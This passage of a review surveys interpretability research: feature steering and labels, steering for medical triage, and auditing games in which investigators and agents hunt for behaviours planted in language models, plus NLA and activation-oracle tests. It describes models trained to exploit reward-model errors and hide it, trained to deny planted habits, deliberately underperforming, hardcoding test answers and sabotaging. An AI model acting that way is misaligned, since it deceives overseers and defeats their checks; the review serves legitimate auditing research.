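One of them, a layer 18 feature that fired on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese, worked much as the Golden Gate Bridge feature had. Given the opening "My favorite drink is", the unsteered model wrote about margaritas and mojitos, but with the feature raised it wrote about coffee. With the feature lowered, the model continued a sentence about a Swedish breakfast item from Brazil with "100% natural" instead of "100% Arabica coffee". More abstract features worked too. Raising one labelled as regret, mourning and sadness turned cheerful openings about summer into sorrowful ones.

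Layer 29 has a feature labelled "references to coffee" that fires on the letters "coff". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model stopped writing "coffin" and used words such as "casket". Another feature, labelled as being about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, also fired on a photographer's exposure settings, and suppressing it removed the word "exposure" from a text about cameras. In both cases the effect of steering was consistent with what the feature fired on, but the label was wrong. Someone who relied on the first label to keep a chatbot from discussing coffee would also have changed its wording about funerals.

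A feature's response can depend as much on context as on subject. A feature labelled as drinks, particularly wine and coffee, fires after "cup of" and "drank", including in "cup of poison", but not on the word "coffee" alone. Labels were also little help in telling similar features apart. For each of five coffee features in layer 18, Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms that its label fit especially well. The matching feature responded most strongly to its own terms in only two of the five groups, and chance alone would give one.

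They found steering most useful in the middle layers. It tended to make the output chaotic in early layers and to have little effect in late ones. The right strength varied by feature. A strength of 2 was enough for the layer-18 coffee feature, while features for lists and for "would have" needed up to 15. (These numbers multiply the direction itself, so they are not comparable with $\alpha$ in Wang and colleagues' formula.) At strength 5, a feature about coffee and health made the model name coffee as its favorite drink. At 6 and 8 the model named hot tea instead, and at 8 its grammar began to suffer.

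When Ronge and colleagues steered a tennis feature, the model's stated favorite sport changed from baseball without steering to soccer at strength 1 and tennis at strength 2. They take this as a sign that steering can produce unexpected results before it produces the intended one. The evidence is weak, because they show only one continuation for each strength and the model's words were sampled partly at random. Any small disturbance might have changed baseball to soccer. Steering a few unrelated features at strength 1, many times each, would show whether the change to soccer had anything to do with the tennis feature.

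Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that they chose all of these examples, so the examples don't show how often steering fails. They argue that a tool for safety-critical work shouldn't have failures that are so easy to find. That objection is fair when steering is a safeguard that has to work unattended, but less fair when an experimenter can try a feature and discard it.

### Missed medical emergencies

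Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested steering on a practical task: correcting a model's mistakes in medical triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. They used 400 short cases, of which 144 contained a hazard such as an overdose or a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the hazards and missed 79. Steerling-8B, a model built around a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts, detected 51.

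The researchers tried four kinds of intervention. In Steerling, they changed the concepts most associated with each type of hazard. In Qwen, they trained an SAE and clamped 20 features associated with hazards. The other two, activation patching and a "truthfulness separator vector", are nearly the same. Both add the average difference between Qwen's activations on detected and missed hazards, one at layer 22 and the other at layer 23. The table shows the best result for each method, alongside the available random controls. The Steerling rows cover only the physician-written cases.

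| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts (Steerling) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Hazard-associated SAE features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Random SAE features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Truthfulness separator vector (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

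Even the best method left 76% of the errors uncorrected. That result may also overstate how well the method works, because Basu and colleagues computed the direction from the same hazard cases they tested it on. The comparison also covers only hazards. A model that answered "emergency" to every message would correct all 79 errors and lose no detections, so the number of harmless cases the steered model flags matters just as much.

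The zero for SAE steering is weak evidence about SAEs in general. Basu and colleagues had no ready-made SAE for this model, so they trained one with 16,384 features on 62,662 tokens from the 400 cases themselves, fewer than four tokens per feature. Wang and colleagues trained each of their 90 SAEs on about 500 million tokens. Basu and colleagues' SAE also had 1,455 features active on the average token, far more than the densest of those 90.

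The choice of features is also doubtful. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A feature that responds only to physicians' prose would appear to be associated with hazards, and some of the 3,695 features that passed the statistical test may have passed for this reason. The imbalance also affects the paper's main comparison. A simple classifier applied to Qwen's activations ranked a hazard above a harmless case 98.2% of the time, which Basu and colleagues interpret as near-perfect internal knowledge that the model fails to act on. But a classifier that could only distinguish physicians' prose from patients' messages would score about 83%. The 98.2% is also a different measure from the 45% of hazards that Qwen detected, so the "53-point gap" between them has no clear meaning.

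The keyword search used to judge Qwen's answers may have counted some detected hazards as missed. A refined search raised the share detected from 45% to 73%, which would leave about 39 hazards missed instead of 79.

### Labels, features or the intervention

Basu and colleagues explain the lack of effect by saying that later layers compensate for a change made at a single layer. That can't be a general rule, because Ronge and colleagues and Wang and colleagues changed outputs by steering at a single middle layer. A simpler possible explanation is that the intervention was too weak. Basu and colleagues set the features to their average level in correctly detected cases, or to twice that level, which is well below the ten times maximum used in the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration. Random features had no effect either, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the features were badly chosen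 or the intervention was too weak. Raising the strength until the text changed would have settled that.

Labels can't explain this result, because Basu and colleagues picked the SAE features with a statistical test and didn't use labels. Labels probably don't explain the Steerling result either. Steerling's developers trained the model to match named concepts, yet changing the relevant concepts did no better than changing random ones. Nearly all of the concept activations were close to zero, and Basu and colleagues conclude that the concept layer contributes little to the model's output. If so, changing a concept would have little effect even if its name were correct.

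Labels clearly matter in other cases. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed only the labels, not the features or the steering, more labels matched the steered text. A better label alone would also have prevented the surprise for "coff" and "exposure".

The main defence of SAE steering is that researchers have been steering the wrong features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* makes this case, and proposes choosing features by an "output score" that measures their effect on what the model writes. Wang and colleagues tested that score against a selection rule of their own. They give the model the neutral opening "From my experience," and compare the probability of its most likely next token before and after amplifying a feature:

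$$\Delta C = \log \frac{p_{\text{before}}}{p_{\text{after}}}$$

If the top probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9, $\Delta C$ is about −0.59. They favour features with large changes in either direction, on the grounds that a feature that leaves the next token alone is unlikely to steer anything. Average AxBench scores, out of 2, were as follows:

| Features steered | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
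|---|---|---|---|
| All 100, no selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Chosen by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Chosen by $\Delta C$ | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selecting features with the second rule at least doubled the scores, so the defence is right that the average feature is a poor guide to what the best ones can do. The size of the improvement is less certain. Wang and colleagues tried several cut-offs for each SAE and kept whichever steered best, which would raise the score somewhat even if $\Delta C$ were uninformative. They report that their rule beats the output score by 52.5% on average, but the averages in the table imply about 30%.

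They then tested whether SAEs with better labels gain more from selection, and found no relation ($\tau$ = −0.07). This doesn't show that the gap between good labels and good steering widens among the most effective features, as they suggest, because they correlated label scores with the percentage gain and not with the final steering score. For example, if one SAE's steering score rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and that of another SAE with better labels rises from 0.2 to 0.4, both gain 100%, but the SAE with better labels scores twice as high before and after selection.

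The scores remain low, which is a larger problem for the defence. The best average is 0.399 out of 2, where a text graded 1 on all three counts would score 1. The table also omits the obvious alternative of asking the model to mention the concept. The title of the 2025 paper that introduced AxBench states that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". Selection narrows that gap, but only a comparison with a prompt could show whether it closes it.

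Users who select features by effect still need labels, but to learn what a feature does rather than to choose it, because $\Delta C$ shows only that the feature has an effect. These labels should preferably draw on outputs. Wang and colleagues wrote their labels from activating texts, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues steered features picked at random, so neither study combined selection by effect with output-based labels.

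The triage study can't refute the defence, because Basu and colleagues chose their SAE features by what accompanies hazards in the input, and according to the defence, features shouldn't be chosen that way. Their most successful direction was instead tied to the model's answers, since it came from the difference between cases that Qwen detected and cases that it missed. In a fair test on the same task, researchers would use a properly trained SAE, choose features by their effect on the model's answers, count false alarms, and include a prompt instructing the model to watch for emergencies. Basu and colleagues ran Steerling with a safety-focused instruction added to the prompt, but left that run out of their head-to-head comparison.

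## Finding behaviours planted in a language model

Auditing games test how well investigators can find unknown flaws in language models, much as planted triggers did for image classifiers. One team trains a model to have a hidden objective or habit. Investigators who don't know what it is try to find it with an assigned set of tools.

### A model trained to please its grader

Marks and colleagues introduced the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The target model exploits the mistakes of reward models, the networks that grade a chatbot's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how a variant of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 acquired this objective. Researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a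 fake University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, but one is scoring answers lower if they tell people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to conceal this.

When a model adds chocolate to an omelette recipe, the investigator has found only a symptom. To succeed, they have to find the hidden objective that explains all the symptoms. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams did. This shows that people can find one, but four teams are too few to separate the value of a tool from the skill of the people using it. The same people also can't repeat the test once they know the answer.

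Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic therefore replaced the people with a language-model agent that can play any number of times. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), their agent won 13% of its games. Its main weakness was sticking to an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%. These figures may somewhat overstate how well the agent performs, because the team also used this game to develop it.

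### From a labelled feature to the training data

Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds training documents by meaning, were key to winning. In one example, the agent used interpretability to hypothesise that the target model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model. For this purpose, a feature only has to suggest a subject to ask about.

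Finding the motive usually also required going from the feature to the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the earlier agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the target, but failed with one whose training data lacked the fake Oxford documents. They suspect that the first SAE was a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. This fits how people use features, because if the texts that most strongly activate a feature are about the Oxford paper, anyone who opens the feature will read about the paper even if the label doesn't mention it.

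Ordinary search is then the right baseline, and a strong one. In a 2026 version of the game, agents that could search only the first-stage data often searched for "reward model" or something similar and found the documents almost immediately. Agents that could search all the training data did worse. They mostly searched the later stages, where they expected misbehaviour to start.

However, an auditor may not have the training data, and a real fault may not come from any identifiable set of documents. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite another 2025 game in which conversation alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

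### Questions for an activation oracle

Two newer tools don't use a dictionary of features. They describe a layer's full set of activations at one or more tokens of a particular text, so they write a new description each time, whereas a feature label is written once for all inputs.

The first is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) give the oracle a prompt with placeholder tokens followed by a question in plain English. They add the other model's activations at the placeholders, scaled to the size of the oracle's own. They train the oracle on about a million examples, including questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and tasks that require predicting the words just before or after a passage.

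They then questioned the oracle about models with secrets. In the game Taboo, each of 20 models gives hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On another task, finding a coded instruction that a model was secretly following, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier interpretability method 52%. On two of three secret-keeping tasks, the oracle matched or beat the best method that needs no access to activations. On all three, the best such method was to have the model complete a user's message that began with words like "The secret is".

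The oracle is often wrong, and it tends to answer even when it has little evidence. It may also answer correctly without reading anything hidden. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. Karvonen and colleagues tested for this by training models on facts about invented people, then giving each model only a name. Oracles for three open models stated the right fact about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without oracle training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The name alone doesn't contain these facts, so the oracles must have drawn on something the models had learned.

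### How a natural language autoencoder is trained

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no question. It consists of two retrained copies of the target model. The first, the verbalizer, receives a list of activations in place of one token and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the original list. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train both to reduce the squared error, and report success as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

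$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert_2^2, \qquad \mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert_2^2}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $V(h)$ the description, $R$ the reconstructor, $\bar h$ the average list, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over many texts. If always guessing $\bar h$ gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

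The two copies first learn from Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of short texts, which brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. In the main stage, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activations and is rewarded more for those that lead to a better reconstruction. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information is in their ordinary meaning rather than in a private code, which the two copies could in theory develop.

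### Invented details

This training doesn't check whether a description is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a sentence can be enough to recover a model's state while making a false claim about it. For example, a description might read "a storm near a lighthouse, and the model suspects a test". If the reconstructor can recover the state from the first half alone, the second half can be false without making the reconstruction worse.

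*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment that supports this argument. NLA descriptions distinguished the true account of an activation from accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent account of the same activation with one, two or four false claims, they distinguished the true account only 56% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

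False claims are common. For a text about Korean historical records, the explanation from Anthropic's NLA named a source that the text doesn't mention, and for a couplet about a rabbit, its explanation included a made-up line about a white jacket. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general subject were more reliable than specific details, and that true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. They advise reading for themes and confirming anything important by another method. But they could measure these patterns only for claims about the text, which anyone can check. Auditors want claims about what the model suspects or intends, and nobody knows how often those are false.

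A better reconstruction doesn't necessarily make a description more useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs for the open model Qwen3-8B. All their measures of usefulness improved in the first 100 training steps, but some then declined while the reconstruction kept improving. Adding a judge that rewarded true claims and penalized false ones made the descriptions substantially more accurate. They used the judge only for the last 50 steps because using it throughout made the descriptions vague. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, instead trained the verbalizer to distinguish whole ranges of possible activations, and report that this limited the growth of invented claims during training. Anthropic's NLAs showed no such growth, though their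 rate of false claims was already substantial.

### Anthropic's auditing test of May 2026

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether such descriptions could reveal the motive of the Haiku model without access to its training data. The investigator was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it had no knowledge of the original game. It could talk to the target and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. The NLA and SAE had been trained only on generic text. A report counted as a success if it established that the target's odd habits exploited known errors of reward models.

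Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the target to show a habit, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and ran the NLA over the answer. Some descriptions referred to the habit as a known bias of reward models, most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The SAE had features for individual habits, including chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

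A win rate near 13% is more useful than it sounds if investigations are inexpensive to run and someone can recognize a correct report. Ten independent runs would include at least one win 75% of the time ($1 - 0.87^{10}$), compared with 26% at a win rate of 3%. Real runs may all fail for the same reason, though, so repeating them may help less.

The comparison was not fully blind. The researchers trained the NLA and the SAE on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. The output of NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model, the depth used for Anthropic's other NLA evaluations, often mentioned specific habits but never the reward models. An auditor who didn't know the answer would have had no reason to prefer the earlier layer and might have missed the motive.

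The NLA also had an advantage over the SAE because it started as a copy of the target. The target had been trained on the fake Oxford documents, so the verbalizer began with whatever the target had learned from them, even though NLA training didn't include them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that NLA training drew out this latent knowledge. An auditor may not care where a correct answer came from, but an answer that came from this knowledge wouldn't show that the NLA was reading the activations. One check would be to give the verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku model. Any mention of reward-model bias would then come from the verbalizer itself.

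The grading is another possible weakness. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, using instructions that two of the researchers had adjusted until its grades matched their own on 22 reports. They also added a clause giving credit for evidence from inside the model, because the earlier grader had undervalued it. The clause is reasonable, but it mostly helps reports that use tools like the NLA.

An NLA raised agents' success rate even when they could search all the training data, but it did not help those that searched only the first-stage data. It also did not significantly increase the number of individual habits that agents found. It helped by naming the motive behind habits that agents could already find by talking to the target.

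### AuditBench

*AuditBench* tests whether tools that produce good evidence help an investigator across many planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviours, including flattering the user, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's interests. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. All then had milder or stricter training to stop them from admitting the behaviour when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the models trained on documents admitted it on about 51% of test prompts before this training and about 2% after the stricter form.

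The investigator, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target and had one extra tool in each condition. It investigated every model 16 times with each tool. After each investigation, it made up to ten guesses about the behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate over all models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with many automatically written prompts | 58.0% |
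| Having the target write the user's message, with automatic prompts | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the target's answer, with automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without automatic prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Answers steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools uses the model's internals. SAE features helped little on any type of target. Activation oracles were among the best of the interpretability tools, but these tools as a group helped mainly on the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviours from documents and had milder training against admitting them. The tools raised the success rate on those targets from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. On targets with the stricter training, agents did three to four points worse with the interpretability tools than with chat alone.

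SAE labels did make a clear difference on one model, which had a hidden bias against AI regulation. With only chat, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs. When it was shown SAE features about AI governance and criticism of government, it asked the model about AI policy and found the bias in 8 of 16. Sheshadri and colleagues chose this example because the tool worked, and other tools did better on the same model. The agent found the bias in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with automatically written prompts.

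Some tools gave good evidence that the agent failed to use, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the "tool-to-agent gap". The agent never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available. Misleading evidence could also distract the agent. When steered towards honesty, models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued these instead of the real one.

Even relevant labels often weren't enough for the agent to find the hidden behaviour. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE tool correctly showed a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding. The connection is obvious to someone who knows the answer, so testing a tool on its own can be misleading. The judge in those tests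 knows the hidden behaviour and only has to decide whether the tool's output points to it.

The results may underestimate how much labels would help a better investigator. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a person or a stronger agent might have asked about cheating. The SAE tool also drew its features from 50 generic prompts, so it could easily miss a behaviour that appears only in a special context. One target model responded to Anthropic researchers only with praise and treated everyone else normally, and no interpretability tool helped the agent find this. The agent found the behaviour in nearly every run when the target model itself wrote the user's messages, because some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic.

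Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an investigator would recognize a harmless model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, included two harmless models alongside three trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. Tossing a coin for each model would classify all five correctly about once in 32 tries. The result is encouraging, but nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide the sabotage.

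### Are planted behaviours easier to find?

The main objection to all these tests is that planting a behaviour may leave marks that natural faults lack. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) supports this objection with evidence from 33 models, each trained on a single narrow subject. The researchers compared each model's activations with those of the original model on unrelated text. The differences alone revealed the training subject, and an agent that used them did much better than one that could only talk to the model. The paper calls these traces "artificially strong" compared with what realistic training on varied data would leave.

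*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) plants the same behaviours in different ways and shows that the strength of the traces they leave depends on the training method. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest type of target and 22.2% on the hardest. A tool's success rate on one planted behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on a real fault.

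But planting can also make a behaviour harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 19 models with planted habits. Some of the models had lost general ability during training. They read the activations with the logit lens, a simple method that shows which words a middle layer is already making more likely. The lens revealed the habit better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). Crude training can therefore damage a model enough to hide what a tool would otherwise find. Planted behaviours may also be harder to find because researchers train the models to deny them, while many natural faults are easy to see.

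Planted behaviours are still useful for testing because the experimenters know the right answer, so they can count both wins and failures in an auditing game. By contrast, when an NLA description suggests that a model suspects it is being tested, there is no known answer to check the description against. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* makes this case while granting that planted behaviours may not resemble real ones. *Would this change your answer?* says it is unclear whether the gains on planted behaviours carry over to those that arise naturally.

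Investigators can occasionally confirm the cause of a natural fault afterwards. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the user's message mentioned vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they later found such examples. This is a single success without a baseline, and a researcher who saw a Russian answer to an English question might have checked the training data anyway.

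Researchers can also create tests with known answers without planting anything. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that were impossible because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where the model invented a result without saying so. Some NLA descriptions of those passages used phrases such as "mock license records". In another test, the model had to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, it did better when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better still by reading the text, so an auditor with access to a model like that wouldn't need the NLA for this task.

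## Predicting whether an edited prompt changes the answer

Planted behaviours give investigators a known answer to look for. To find the cause of a natural fault, researchers have to edit the prompt, run the model again and see whether the fault disappears. In August 2026, Adam Karvonen, Euan Ong, Subhash Kantamneni and Samuel Marks used thousands of these experiments to test three tools that read a model's activations, including an SAE with labelled features. They report in *Would this change your answer?* that none of the tools helped an AI agent predict the results.

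### Counterfactual simulatability

The test uses a standard from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), which holds that a good explanation lets people predict what the model will do when the input changes. Suppose a chatbot won't recommend a restaurant and explains that it doesn't give opinions. Anyone who believes this will expect it not to recommend a film either. If it does recommend one, the explanation was misleading, however plausible it sounded.

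Formally, a person who has seen an input $x$, the output $o$ and an explanation $e$ forms a mental model

$$h_{x,e,o} : X \to O \cup \{\bot\}$$

which assigns to each new input the output that the person expects, or $\bot$ if they can't tell. The explanation is precise if these expectations match what the model does, and general if it also applies to inputs unlike the original. "I don't give opinions" is general but, in this case, imprecise.

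Researchers have run similar tests with older explanation methods. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five methods on text and tabular data and found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. People's ratings of the explanations also didn't predict how much the explanations helped them.

### From a chat log to a tested cause

Karvonen's team call their method CHIVE, for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. It has four steps:

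1. Sample. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Screen. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for deciding whether a response shows the behaviour.
3. Investigate. An agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and has another model answer the same yes-or-no question about them.
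4. Verify. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the team keep only investigations that score at least 8 out of 10.

One investigation examined a coding mistake by Google's Gemma 3 27B. A user asked the model to explain an animation script containing `randomNum(max, min)`, which returns `Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min`. For `randomNum(10, 2)`, the code picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so the result is between 2 and 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma gave a range that stopped at or near the first argument, such as 2 to 9, though it had usually explained each step correctly.

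| Change to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| `max` and `min` renamed `a` and `b` | 3% |
| Only `max` renamed | 17% |
| Only `min` renamed | 7% |
| Both renamed, to `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| The function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| A comment added to explain what the two numbers do | 73% |
| A request to look for bugs | 43% |

The names are misleading because together they suggest the two ends of a range. The rest of the script doesn't contribute to the confusion, and even a comment with the right explanation barely helps.

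The agent's written explanation is less reliable than these measurements. The agent rejects the idea that Gemma was reluctant to point out a bug, although asking for bugs halved the error rate. Karvonen's team therefore base their test only on measured outcomes. They turn each experiment into a claim that a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discard anything in between. Renaming both parameters gives a true claim, while adding the comment would give a false one. The false claims are not easy to spot, because the agent had thought every edit worth trying.

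### Five readings of the model's activations

The predictor in the main test was Claude Opus 4.8. It read the transcript and one claim, then gave the probability that the claim was true. In the baseline condition it had nothing else. In the other conditions it could also make up to five calls to one tool:

- With an activation oracle, each call answered one question about a chosen part of the transcript.
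- With an NLA, each call returned descriptions of the activations at up to 32 tokens.
- With an SAE, each call returned the labels of the 15 most active features at each of up to 32 tokens, so the agent could read as many as 2,400 labels for a single claim.

The agent could not edit the prompt or steer the model, because that would have come close to running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict.

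The test used 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B. The score, AUROC, is the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. For Gemma, the scores with three different predictors were:

| Predictor | Transcript only | Activation oracle | NLA | SAE labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
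| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No predictor did better with a tool than with the transcript. Gemini did much worse with the NLA and somewhat worse with the SAE. The tools didn't help with Qwen3-8B either.

Karvonen's team tried several ways to get a better result. They varied the number of calls from two to ten and the number of tokens per call from 16 to 64, but neither changed Opus's score by more than about 0.01. For short transcripts, they gave the agent the NLA's description of every token. They also had another model, Claude Fable 5, optimize the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, and they repeated the test on all 4,433 Gemma claims, including those they had filtered out as vague, confounded or hard to reproduce. When they let Qwen3-8B reason before answering,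 the transcript-only score rose to 0.87, but the tools still added nothing.

The SAE result depends partly on the quality of the labels, which were existing ones from Neuronpedia. Sentences written from Neuronpedia's standard labels often fail to activate the feature. Better labels might have helped the agent a little, but poor labels are probably not the main reason for the failure, because the activation oracle and the NLA don't use feature labels and didn't help either.

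A more serious uncertainty is how high a predictor could score without running the edits. If 0.81 is near the limit, no tool could have shown much benefit.

### The missing causal link

Every claim links a feature of the prompt to a behaviour. The tools' outputs nearly always described both, but the agent could already see both in the transcript and needed to know whether one caused the other. A language model checked the NLA descriptions that the agent had requested for 479 true claims about Gemma, and found the causal link stated explicitly for three of them (0.6%). Checking the descriptions of every token in the transcripts raised this only to 1.2%.

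Weaker hints were more common. The descriptions gave some support to the proposed link for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, so they contained information. But adding these hints to the transcript-only prediction improved its AUROC by only 0.001. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* makes a similar point about tests that involve matching NLA descriptions to the right conversation. A summary of the conversation would be enough to pass such a test, so a high score doesn't show that the NLA has access to anything beyond the transcript.

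The NLA changed the agent's verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, and more than four fifths of these changes were towards "no effect". The agent's accuracy therefore fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. The agent may have inferred that there was no causal link because the descriptions didn't mention one. That is a poor inference if the descriptions almost never mention causal links, even when they exist.

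Two cases from earlier runs show how this inference can succeed or fail. In the first, Gemma had recommended MiniLM, a model that can't generate text, for building a chatbot. The edit added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. Nothing in the NLA descriptions suggested that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from those that don't, so the agent correctly lowered its probability that the edit would matter from 0.50 to 0.25. In the second, Gemma had turned a tabloid headline about an actor who "gave the crew more than expected" into a story about secret charity. Replacing "crew" with "fans" removed the charity from the story. The NLA descriptions of "crew" contained nothing about giving, so the agent wrongly lowered its probability from 0.34 to 0.20.

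Descriptions can also point to the wrong cause. Gemma once called a tool for the streaming site Twitch with the channel name "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of a different tool. The NLA descriptions were about famous streamers, so the agent concluded that changing the default wouldn't matter, but the change eliminated the behaviour.

The causal link may be missing because activations record the model's state on one input, and a causal claim also depends on what the model would do on another. Bazzani and Mossing found some support for this. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, a judge had to decide from an NLA description whether the mark had misled the model or it would have made the same mistake anyway. Their improved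 NLAs, which read many layers and earlier tokens, did better on most of their other tests but not on this one. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done otherwise.

Alternatively, the tools may fail to report information that is there, or finding it may require studying the model's weights. Karvonen's team leave these possibilities open. Their test also excludes interventions, the usual way to establish a causal link inside a model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* recounts an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they suppressed a feature for Texas and added one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step, and it doesn't depend on anyone's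 reading of a description.

### Simple behaviours and harder questions

The users in this test were AI agents, so the result can't show whether labels would help a person make these predictions. People might be better at ignoring irrelevant output, or they might give up long before reading 2,400 labels. They would still lack the same causal information.

The behaviours were also fairly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories. Auditors at AI companies tend to study more sophisticated ones, such as a model writing code to fool its grader. In the post accompanying *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen's team accept that these tools may work better on sophisticated behaviours, which may have clearer internal representations. But they argue that failure on behaviours with simple, checkable causes is not an encouraging sign for harder ones.

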